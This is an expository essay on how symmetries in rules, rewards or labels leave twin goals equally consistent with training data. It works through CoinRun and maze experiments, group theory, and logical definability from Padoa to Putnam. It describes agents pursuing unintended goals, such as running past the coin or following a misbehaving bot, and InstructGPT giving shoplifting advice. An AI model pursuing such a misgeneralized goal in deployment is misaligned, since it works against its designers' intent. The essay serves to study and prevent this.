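# Symmetries of a specification as a source of undetectable goal misgeneralization

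## Goals, specifications and what training can show

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system that did well in training stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It can happen because training provides only limited evidence about the goal, and several goals may fit that evidence. Symmetry is one reason why several fit. Swapping two things in a designer's rules or feedback, such as 0 and 1, sometimes leaves the rules or feedback unchanged, even though the swap changes what the designer meant. A learner that has the two reversed is consistent with all the evidence it received, and its error may be discovered only after deployment.

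A *specification* is all the rules, rewards, demonstrations, comparisons or labels that the designer supplies to define the goal. The *intended goal* is the goal the designer meant, written R* when it is a reward function and φ* when it is a mapping from signals, such as camera images, to concepts. An *interpretation* is any goal or concept mapping that satisfies the specification, intended or not. Two interpretations are *observationally equivalent* with respect to a source of evidence if they predict exactly the same evidence from it, even if they differ in every other respect.

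### Ways of supplying a goal

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where an episode starts and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

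A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s through action a to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps weighs about 1.2. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average, over everything that chance might bring, of the discounted sum

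R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Training changes the policy. Any "goal" of the finished agent is something an observer attributes to it on the strength of how it behaves.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller, Alice, by assigning weights to cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice takes a non-stop night flight twice. The first costs 7 units, and she chooses it over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. The second costs 8, and the alternatives are one-stop flights at 5 (night) and 7 (day). Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per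 stop and −3 for flying at night, so her first choice scores −10 and the alternatives −12 and −13. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 also rank that choice first, at 9 against 1 and 3, and they rank her second choice first too. An assistant that learns these weights goes on to book expensive flights at night.

Learning from comparisons requires less of people. They look at two outputs and pick the better one, a program fits a reward model to many of these picks, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well on that model. The usual statistical model of these picks assumes that the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the predictions, so the old and new scores belong to the same *equivalence class of rewards*, a set of reward functions that a given source of data cannot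 distinguish, even with unlimited data.

### The CoinRun experiment

Researchers have informally discussed goal misgeneralization since at least 2016. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed a special case in which the trained model itself searches for good actions according to its own objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which do not depend on the agent running such a search. In an earlier version, they called the problem "objective robustness failure"; they took the present name from Shah and colleagues.

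Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The behaviour held across ten training runs with different random seeds.

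In further runs, the researchers varied the share of *training* levels with a randomly placed coin from none to 20%. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin but reached the end. Missing the coin but reaching the end became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had a displaced coin, and rarer still with more. The other 98% or so varied in layout and difficulty, but this variety did not separate the coin from the end of the level.

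An agent that is not pursuing the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, which complicates the scoring. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often a policy would miss a coin it could not see, and found that even agents trained with a fixed coin missed it somewhat less often than that. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the fixed-coin case with a different scoring method. The trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. Skill at staying alive could explain a gap this small, and recordings show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The team then used its proprietary method to generate both candidate rewards, "coin" and "right-hand end", and had a person choose between them. With that one bit of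 feedback and some further training, the success rate rose to 71.70%.

Shah and colleagues also replicated the experiment. The agent they trained with the coin in a fixed position earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which is strong evidence that it was not pursuing the coin. Another agent, trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, later collected coins anywhere.

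The rewards also fit goals other than "coin" and "end of the level". Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", though both were trained on the same coin rewards.

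The same team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that counts as a mistake depends entirely on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, which the training rewards don't show.

### Faulty rewards and lost skills

CoinRun's reward function correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, wherever it was, and for nothing else. If the designers had instead rewarded reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the reward function would have been at fault. This kind of failure, in which a system earns high reward for behaviour nobody wanted, is called specification gaming or reward misspecification. In a new situation, an agent that games a faulty reward still scores well by that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly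 by the reward it was trained on.

The code for the CoinRun reward is correct for a coin in any position, but the learner received rewards only on levels where the coin was at the end. One can fairly object that a specification which allows the wrong goal is not fully correct, and the objection has force if the specification includes only what reached the learner. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction between the specification and what reaches the learner when they describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect. The distinction can be hard to apply to real systems. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who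 rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from simple incompetence. Shah and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* of performing a task if, without any tuning, the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the test setting, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other. The definition does not require the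 model to have a desire or an internal representation of a goal.

One of their examples shows both sides of the distinction. An agent in a simulated 3D world must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learns to follow an expert bot that visits them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated penalties, doing far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Language models can fail in a similar way without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It then asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

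*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers some evidence that attributing a goal to such systems is more than a manner of speaking. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of them unlike anything in its training. They fitted one score per object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent reached more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the training rewards did not require the agents to be this consistent.

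Exact equivalence during training makes this kind of failure possible, but the failure can also occur without it. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples, which bring reward, and shields, which only protect it from monsters. After training on short episodes with monsters nearly always present, the agent kept gathering shields in long episodes after the monsters had gone. The training rewards had never favoured shields for their own sake, but the agent did well enough without using this distinguishing information.

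### Two bits and a flip

Symmetry produces the exact kind of ambiguity, and the smallest case needs only two bits. Suppose a learner receives photographs of pairs of switches, each switch up (1) or down (0), and the only label on a photograph records whether the two bits differ. The learner has to find a mapping φ from the picture of a switch to a bit. The intended mapping φ* reads "up" as 1. Its twin φ′ reads "up" as 0, so φ′(x) = 1 − φ*(x) for every switch x. For any two switches x and y,

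φ′(x) − φ′(y) = −(φ*(x) − φ*(y)),

and the left side is zero exactly when the right side is. Both mappings predict "same" and "differ" on the same photographs, however many the designer collects. Comparisons are still informative up to a point. Ten switches allow 1,024 assignments of bits, and nine comparisons, each switch with the next, cut these to two. The tenth comparison leaves the same two standing, as does the thousandth.

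The reversal is harmless as long as the system only has to recognise differences. It matters when someone connects the learned bit to something else, such as a controller that cuts the power whenever a switch reads 1. A mapping like φ′, which satisfies every rule but differs from the intended mapping, is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, has terms for the parts of this example. A *permutation* rearranges the members of a set, with no two sent to the same place. Flipping both bits permutes the four possible pairs, exchanging 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. A *group* of permutations is a collection that contains the permutation that changes nothing, the reverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. Doing nothing and flipping both bits form a group of two, since flipping twice restores the original pair. If either bit may also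 be flipped alone, the group has four members.

The *orbit* of an object is everything the group can turn it into. Under the group of two, the orbit of 01 consists of 01 and 10, and the orbit of φ* consists of φ* and φ′. The rule "the bits differ" has two solutions, 01 and 10. Flipping both bits swaps them and leaves the set of solutions unchanged, so the flip is an *automorphism* of that set. Flipping only one bit turns them into 00 and 11, the solutions of the opposite rule. Only two of the four members of the larger group, "do nothing" and "flip both", therefore preserve the rule, and together they form its *stabiliser*. A *pin* is a label that fixes one item's value, such as "this switch is 1". If the designer adds this pin, φ′ makes a false prediction about that switch, and the stabiliser of the rule and pin together contains only "do nothing".

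### Undetectable by which tests?

A wrong interpretation is undetectable relative to a stated set of tests if it and the intended interpretation predict the same result on every test in the set. "Undetectable" has no definite meaning unless the set is stated. "Go to the right-hand end" is undetectable relative to CoinRun's training levels, but one level with a displaced coin can expose it, and the designer could have found such a level by chance by varying the levels more. The reversed mapping φ′ is undetectable relative to all possible comparisons of switches, so collecting more comparisons will never expose it, although one pin does.

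*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version for agents. Two goals are ambiguous on a set of situations if they have the same optimal policies in each of them. Suppose a rival goal is ambiguous with the training goal on some set, but all of its optimal policies do very badly by the training goal in some situation outside that set. An agent that is highly capable at the rival goal everywhere will also behave optimally for the training goal inside the set. A training process that accepts any capable agent with optimal behaviour there may therefore accept this one, even though it fails in the situation outside. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It also applies only to tests of behaviour. On CoinRun's training levels, a goal that gives a reward of 10 for the coin has the same optimal actions as one that gives 5 for the end of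 the level, but a test that could measure the rewards an agent expects would distinguish them.

A *distinguishing environment* is one in which the intended goal and its rival call for different behaviour. Including a few of these in training may not be enough to rule out the rival goal, because training never optimises perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and let ε be the shortfall in average return that training tolerates. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere stays within the tolerated shortfall, because it loses at most α in average return. In CoinRun, displacing the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference, but it might not have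 done so if training had tolerated a larger shortfall.

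## How a symmetry leaves several goals equally consistent with the data

The reversed mapping φ′ is consistent with every comparison of switches because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ. The same argument, which takes one line of algebra, applies to any kind of goal and any source of data.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) models a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns f(R), the data the source would produce if R were the true goal. These data may be a probability distribution, which represents an unlimited number of samples. If the intended goal is R*, the learner observes x = f(R*). A reasonable learner ends up with some R′ for which f(R′) = x, but x gives it no basis for choosing one such R′ over another.

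Now let g be a relabelling such as "swap items A and B". It acts on goals: gR gives A the value that R gave B, and gives B the value that R gave A. It also acts on data: g·x is the same record with the names A and B exchanged. Suppose that the source treats all names alike, so that relabelling the goal and then collecting data has the same result as collecting the data and then relabelling them:

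f(gR) = g·f(R).

Mathematicians call such a function equivariant. If the relabelling also leaves the observed data unchanged, so that g·x = x, then

f(gR*) = g·f(R*) = g·x = x,

and gR* fits the data exactly as well as R* does. The choice of learning algorithm plays no part in this, and more data of the same kind cannot help, since x may already stand for infinitely many samples.

The argument needs both equivariance and g·x = x. Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth −1. A source that always reports the value of A is not equivariant. It reports "A is worth 3" for the intended goal and "A is worth −1" for the swapped one, but exchanging the names in the first report gives "B is worth 3". A source that names the better item is equivariant, but the swap changes its report from "A is better" to "B is better", so g·x differs from x. Data from either source would distinguish the intended goal from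 the swapped one.

The relabellings that leave x unchanged form its stabiliser, H. If a goal R fits, so that f(R) = x, then hR also fits for every h in H, because f(hR) = h·f(R) = h·x = x. The set of fitting goals is therefore a union of whole orbits of H. Kocięcki (2011), in *Algebraic Theory of Indentification in Parametric Models*, proves that when a statistical model's predictions stay the same under a group of transformations, the parameters that fit equally well also form a union of whole orbits. They form exactly one orbit if the predictions take a different value on each orbit, which statisticians call maximal invariance.

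Conversely, if a relabelled goal gR* fits the data, then g·x = f(gR*) = x, so g belongs to H. The relabelled versions of R* that fit are therefore exactly those that the stabiliser produces. In general, goals that are not relabelled versions of R* may also fit, but *Statistical Geometry of Group Actions* (2026) treats models in which every candidate comes from transforming a single base distribution. In these models, the data determine the transformation up to those that leave the base distribution unchanged, and determine it completely if only the identity does.

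A relabelling in H need not give a different goal. If A and B have the same value, swapping them leaves the goal unchanged. By the orbit–stabiliser theorem, which Kocięcki quotes, the number of distinct goals in the orbit is the number of relabellings in H divided by the number that leave R* unchanged. Suppose three items are worth 3, 3 and −1, and the learner sees only their total. All six permutations preserve the total and two of them preserve the goal, so there are 6/2 = 3 distinct goals.

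### When the ambiguity matters

Several goals can fit the data without causing any trouble. Skalse and colleagues represent the later use of a learned reward function as a function, here called u, that maps the reward function to whatever the designer wants from it, such as a policy. A learned R′ is good enough for that use if u(R′) = u(R*), so the twin gR* does harm only if u(gR*) differs from u(R*).

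Neural networks have many harmless symmetries, which *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) includes among its examples. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, reorders the parameters but doesn't change the network's output for any input, so the swap doesn't matter to anyone who uses only the outputs.

When the ambiguity matters, more computation will not remove it, because anything a learner calculates from the data alone will be the same for any two goals that produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues prove that any quantity calculated this way is at least as ambiguous as the data itself.

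### Two items that always come together

Suppose an agent gathers items A and B, whose true values are 3 and −1, but must take both or neither during training. The only feedback is the total, 2. If we write a goal as a pair (value of A, value of B), the true goal is R* = (3, −1). Swapping the values gives (−1, 3), which has the same total and so fits the feedback equally well.

Every pair that sums to 2, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (100, −98), fits the data equally well. Kocięcki begins with nearly the same case, an observed quantity equal to the sum of two unknowns plus noise, and calls it artificial, but it comes up in practice. If two parts of a machine fail independently, each at a constant rate, and an engineer records only when the first failure happens, the records determine only the sum of the two rates.

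If the feedback also includes the unsigned difference between the values, 4, then only two candidates on the infinite line still match both the total and the difference. They are (3, −1), where A is worth more, and (−1, 3), where B is, and they form a single orbit under the swap. The designer could also report the product of the values (−3), the larger value (3), or the sum of their squares (10), but each of these is the same for both pairs, as is any other quantity that does not depend on which item is which.

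In deployment, the agent finds A and B separately and can take only one. An agent with the intended goal would take A, which is worth 3, while an agent with the twin goal would take B, whose true value is −1, and so lose 4 in true value by comparison. If the agent still had to take both or neither, it would take both under either goal, and having the twin goal would lose nothing.

Adding the unsigned difference to the feedback did not improve the worst possible outcome of the choice, which stayed at −1. With only the total, the candidates included (100, −98), which is badly wrong about both values but picks the right item. The unsigned difference ruled out that candidate but kept (−1, 3), which picks the wrong item.

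Philosophers of physics face a similar problem with models that differ only by a symmetry, and *Arguments from scientific practice* bases its answer on how much of the world a model covers. Moving everything one metre to the left arguably changes nothing if the model describes the entire universe, but if it describes a few bodies in a laboratory, the move changes their distance from an observer outside the model. A specification also covers only part of the world, so two goals related by a symmetry can match on everything inside it and still differ on something outside, such as a choice between A and B that training never offered.

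A common way to check whether data determine a model's parameters is to change the parameters slightly and see if the predictions change. In the example, this check reveals the ambiguity when the feedback includes only the total, because raising A's value by 0.1 and lowering B's by 0.1 leaves the prediction at 2. Once the feedback also includes the unsigned difference, every small change to (3, −1) alters at least one of the two predictions. The check then misses the ambiguity, because (−1, 3), which gives the same predictions, is too far away for small changes to reach. *Thermodynamic Response Functions* makes the same point about a mixture of two equally common bell curves, centred at μ and −μ, where the data determine the size of μ but not its sign. Kocięcki considers such local checks misplaced in models where orbits account for all of the ambiguity.

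### How far symmetric data can narrow the candidates

If a group of symmetries leaves the data unchanged, the data can't distinguish between candidates in the same orbit, meaning candidates that the symmetries turn into one another. Whether the data can rule out all the other orbits depends on their source. In *Beyond ICA* (2026), the data come from bell-shaped distributions in several dimensions, and the relevant symmetries are the rotations and reflections, in suitable coordinates, that leave such a distribution unchanged. Two candidate maps give the same result on one of these distributions exactly when such a symmetry turns one map into the other, so the data narrow the candidates to a single orbit.

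When the source discards information, the data can fit goals from more than one orbit. *Misspecified Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Non-Uniform Group Orbit Recovery* (2025) studies how to recover a signal from noisy copies, each altered by an unknown transformation, such as a rotation. In some of the settings it considers, complete copies determine a typical signal exactly up to its orbit. If each copy is only a projection, like the shadow of a solid object, several orbits can become indistinguishable. Similarly, the total of the two items discards the difference between them, so it can't distinguish the orbits of (3, −1), (2, 0) and (100, −98), which all total 2.

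The data can determine only the quantities that every symmetry leaves unchanged, which for the two items are the total and the unsigned difference. In *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*, Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for models built from differential equations, such as a model of how insulin regulates blood sugar. They consider transformations that change a model's parameters and hidden states together but preserve its observed outputs at every moment. Perfect data would determine, at least locally, exactly those combinations of parameters that all these transformations leave unchanged. The transformations are continuous, meaning that each can grow gradually from no change. A swap cannot be made gradually, so a designer who looked only for continuous symmetries would miss it.

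### Symmetry or coincidence

A serious problem with explaining ambiguity by symmetry is that a symmetry is always available. Take any two goals R₁ and R₂ that fit the training data, however little they have in common. Define g as the operation that swaps R₁ and R₂ and leaves every other goal unchanged. Then f(gR) = f(R) for every R, so g is a symmetry that relates R₁ to R₂. But calling g a symmetry only restates that the two goals fit the same data.

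Belot (2013) raises this problem for physics in *Symmetry and Equivalence*. On one common account, a theory's symmetries are the transformations that turn solutions of its equations into solutions. Belot calls this the "Fruitless Definition" because it counts any permutation of the solutions as a symmetry, so the number of symmetries depends only on the number of solutions. A theory with five solutions would have 120 symmetries. Requiring the transformations to be smooth barely helps. The solutions for three gravitating bodies of different masses form an 18-dimensional space, and a smooth transformation can carry practically any of them to any other. Yet physicists ordinarily recognize only a few symmetries of this theory, those of space and time.

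The definitions physicists find useful are stricter. In the most familiar one, a symmetry has to come from a transformation of the variables in which the laws are written, such as a shift in position or time. A similar restriction works for goals. The designer first chooses permutations of the items, states, actions or symbols that goals refer to, then checks which permutations leave the data unchanged. "Swap A and B" meets this standard because it is one rule for all goals, and the designer can state it without knowing which goals agree.

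*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) defines a symmetry of a Markov decision process as a permutation of states and actions together that preserves both the transition probabilities and the rewards. Its example is a circular corridor with three states, in which the agent moves left or right and should keep returning to state 2. Moves into state 2 earn 0 and all others earn −1. Swapping state 1 with state 3 and left with right preserves the transitions, the rewards and the goal, so this symmetry doesn't produce a second goal consistent with the data. Suppose instead that the agent should keep returning to state 1. The same swap still preserves the corridor's layout, but it changes the goal to "keep returning to state 3". Someone who watched a demonstrator only through a sensor in state 2 could not tell which of these two goals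 the demonstrator had, if the demonstrator started in state 2 and chose at random between equally good moves.

From a symmetry like this, we can identify the rival goal before any data arrive, and we know that both goals will fit every record the sensor ever makes equally well. If two goals fit the existing records equally well only by coincidence, the next record from the same source may distinguish them.

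The restriction still leaves room for judgement. Adding some amount to A and subtracting it from B can turn (3, −1) into any other pair with the same total. Kocięcki treats these shifts as a group, under which the entire line of candidates is a single orbit. The shifts apply one rule to all goals, so they are less arbitrary than an exchange of two chosen goals. But it is hard to see why anyone would choose them without already knowing that the data record a sum. Whether the total leaves more ambiguity than one orbit therefore depends on the group one starts with. The matter is not settled in physics either. Belot describes several notions of symmetry for a differential equation, none of which has become standard.

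In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but exchanging "coin" and "end of the level" is not a symmetry because it does not preserve the game. The two look different, the wall blocks movement, reaching the coin ends the episode, and a level generator can move the coin without moving the end. The exchange preserves only the rewards on the training levels, which is the agreement that needs explaining. Langosco and colleagues attribute that agreement to correlated features of the environment, which seems right. Their maze experiment with the yellow line also lacks a symmetry, since "yellow" is a colour and "line" is a shape, and no natural relabelling exchanges the two.

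In "Cheese on a Dish", a game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in ordinary levels the cheese shares its square with a dish. Suppose the agent receives one grid of zeros and ones that marks the cheese and another that marks the dish, and the game treats the two objects alike except for the reward. In ordinary levels the two grids are identical, so swapping them changes nothing the agent can observe. A designer could have written down this swap in advance. Levels with the cheese and the dish in different squares break the symmetry, because the reward then follows the cheese alone.

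### When the distinguishing evidence is rare or weak

In a near-symmetry, evidence against the twin goal exists but is scarce. If 1% of training episodes in the two-item example let the agent take only one item, an agent with the intended goal earns 2.01 on average and one with the twin goal earns 1.97. A learner that checked its goal against every training episode would reject the twin after one such episode, but training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05 in average return may still produce an agent with the twin goal.

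Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three small maze games to test how rare distinguishing levels can be before agents learn the wrong goal. They trained agents in the ordinary way on randomly generated levels, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and the mouse kept favouring the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the agents slightly more robust.

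The game closest to an exact symmetry needed the fewest exceptions. Three games are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, because a learner may have little reason to prefer a dish to cheese, while a fixed corner is probably easier to learn than a target that moves.

Evidence can also be common but weak. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With the larger regions, the cheese was rarely in the exact corner, yet the agents relied on location until the region was quite large. This makes sense because an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese in most of these levels and loses little by its mistake.

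A learner that weighs all its evidence correctly can make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. Suppose a distracted teacher correctly names the better of A and B 51% of the time, independently on each occasion. The learner needs roughly 6,800 answers before the majority is right with 95% probability. If the teacher is right exactly 50% of the time, the symmetry is perfect and no number of answers is enough.

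Training can also look for the exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which an adversary selects levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short mainly where the cheese is out of place, so the adversary selects more of those levels. In the corner game, every version of this method learned the intended goal when only 1% of training levels distinguished the two goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the adversary has to come across such a level before it can select it. As these levels became rarer, the weaker versions failed, and when the training pool had none, an adversary could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels. Editing doesn't help if the symmetry is exact, because an agent with the twin goal then earns the full return on every level that anyone can build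 in the training environment.

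## Whether axioms can fix the meaning of their own terms

A designer who discovers a twin goal may try to exclude it by adding rules. Logicians have studied how far this can go, because the axioms of a mathematical theory are also rules, and they use terms such as "point" and "between" without defining them first. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians believed that the axioms of a theory define all its terms together. The geometer Moritz Pasch objected in 1882 that axioms only relate the terms to one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*, which recounts the dispute, dismisses the older view as "nonsense". In modern logic, a *model* of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true. Most theories have many models, and a term may have different meanings in different models.

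### When the other terms settle a term

At a congress in Paris in 1900, the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa presented a way to show that a term cannot be defined from the other terms of a theory. It is enough to find two models of the theory that have the same objects and agree on all the other terms but disagree on this one. A definition from the other terms would give the term the same interpretation in both models, so no such definition exists.

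The theory of commutative groups, which covers anything that adds and subtracts roughly as whole numbers do, has symbols for plus, minus and zero. Minus can be defined from plus and zero, since −a is the element b for which a + b = 0, but plus cannot be defined from minus and zero. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 4 add as on a clock with five hours, so that 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 + 4 = 3. Minus then exchanges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Swapping the names 1 and 4 throughout the addition table leaves zero and minus unchanged, but it turns 4 + 4 = 3 into 1 + 1 = 3, so plus now gives a different result for 1 + 1.

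Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, works through a 1926 example by Adolf Lindenbaum showing that "between" is not definable from "equally far apart" on the real line. A simpler version uses only the points p + q√2, with p and q rational. Exchanging p and q in every point preserves sums and differences, so pairs of points that were equally far apart remain so. But it sends 0, 1 and √2 to 0, √2 and 1, so the point that was in the middle is now at the end.

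In both examples the second model is a relabelled copy of the first, just as the twin goal (−1, 3) was a relabelled copy of (3, −1). The terms that stay fixed correspond to the data.

Padoa also claimed the converse, that two such models exist whenever a term is undefinable. Hodges shows that this is false in general. One counterexample starts with a strong version of arithmetic that has essentially only one model, and adds a word for a set of numbers that no formula describes. Such sets exist because there are more sets of numbers than formulas. Infinitely many new axioms state, for each number, whether it belongs to the set. No two models can then differ only in what the word refers to, yet no formula defines it.

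Evert Beth proved in 1953 that the converse does hold in first-order logic, whose sentences can generalise about all objects but not about all sets of objects. A theory defines a term *implicitly* if any two of its models that have the same objects and agree on all the other terms also agree on this one. It defines the term *explicitly* if some formula in the other terms is true of the same objects as the term in every model. Beth's theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory*, is that every term with an implicit definition also has an explicit one. For instance, two groups with the same plus and zero cannot differ on minus, so there must be a formula for minus. One such formula is a + b = 0, which is true exactly when b is minus a.

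Philosophers say that moral facts supervene on ordinary facts if two situations that match in every ordinary respect must also match morally. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, observes that supervenience resembles implicit definition. Supervenience appeals to philosophers partly because it seems to tie moral facts to ordinary ones without reducing them to a formula. If a first-order theory could express everything at issue, Beth's theorem would guarantee that such a formula exists. By the same theorem, a designer's first-order rules completely settle what one word applies to, given what the others apply to, only if the designer could have replaced that word with a formula in the others.

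A symmetry can also appear only in unintended models. Andréka and Németi (2014), in *Definability Theory Course Notes*, consider the natural numbers with a single operation, "next". Zero is the only number that doesn't follow another, so a relabelling that preserves "next" must leave 0 in place, then 1, then 2, and so on. The structure therefore has no symmetry except the trivial one. Two rules, "0 is even" and "of any number and the next, exactly one is even", pick out the even numbers, but no first-order formula about "next" does. The proof uses a larger model that satisfies the same first-order sentences but contains an extra chain of elements, endless in both directions. Shifting this chain by one step preserves "next", so any formula about "next" is true of all the elements in the chain or of none, whereas evenness would have to alternate. The two rules can be satisfied in two ways on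 the extra chain, so the example doesn't contradict Beth's theorem.

Lars Svenonius turned this kind of argument into a general test in 1959. In the version that *On Logically Cyclic Groups* (2014) gives, a relation in a structure is definable exactly when every automorphism of every elementary extension preserves it. An elementary extension is a larger structure in which the original elements satisfy the same first-order formulas as before. Checking the symmetries of the intended structure is therefore not enough if that structure is infinite. A finite structure, like many sets of constraints that designers give to learning systems, has no larger elementary extension, so checking its own symmetries is enough.

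### Putnam's permutation argument

Padoa's test holds the interpretation of every term but one constant. In "Models and Reality" (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what determines the interpretation of any term. Let π be any permutation of all the objects in the world. If every name that referred to a is reinterpreted to refer to π(a), and every relation R is reinterpreted to hold between π(a) and π(b) exactly when R used to hold between a and b, then every sentence keeps its truth value.

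Suppose the world contains only a cat named Felix, a mat and a cherry, and Felix is on the mat. Let π send Felix to the cherry, the cherry to the mat and the mat to Felix. If we reinterpret every term through π, "Felix" refers to the cherry, "the mat" refers to Felix, and "is on" holds between the cherry and Felix, so "Felix is on the mat" is still true. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in worlds like ours, and "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. By the orbit–stabiliser theorem, a world of ten objects whose only automorphism is the identity has 10!, or 3,628,800, interpretations that make exactly the same sentences true.

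An obvious answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "'cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'", the permutation also reinterprets "refers" and "cause", so the new sentence is still true, like the rest. The same happens to any other sentence we add.

David Lewis argued in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that a constraint on interpretation need not be a sentence in the theory. An interpretation can make the sentence "words refer to natural properties" true without assigning natural properties to any words. Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Cats resemble one another, while the things that a permuted "cat" applies to may have nothing in common. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines truth with naturalness,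 whether or not the theory mentions naturalness.

Michael Devitt and other defenders of causal theories of reference similarly replied that "cat" refers to cats because people have seen and handled them, and that it would do so even if nobody had a theory about it. Putnam thought this begged the question by assuming that "causes" refers to causation. But his objection seems to ask too much of an explanation of reference, since every explanation uses words that refer. A thermostat responds to temperature because of how its parts work, and reinterpreting its manual would not change that.

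But causal contact can't fix what number terms refer to, because nobody has causal contact with numbers, and Lewis's naturalness criterion can't distinguish between equally natural interpretations. It would exclude most of Putnam's permutations but not the reversed mapping φ′, because "up means 1" is no more natural than "up means 0".

### Rigid theories

Most of Putnam's permutations can't be stated in the language they reinterpret. They are as arbitrary as swapping two chosen goals, which counts as a symmetry only on the loosest definition. In *Rigid Theories*, Engler and Zayton (2026) consider only reinterpretations that can be stated in the theory's own language.

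A *self-interpretation* translates the language of a theory into itself so that every theorem becomes a theorem. One formula determines which objects the translated sentences are about, and other formulas replace the basic relations. Words such as "not" and "if" stay the same, and "all objects" becomes "all objects of the chosen kind". The translation may use pairs or longer lists of objects in place of single objects.

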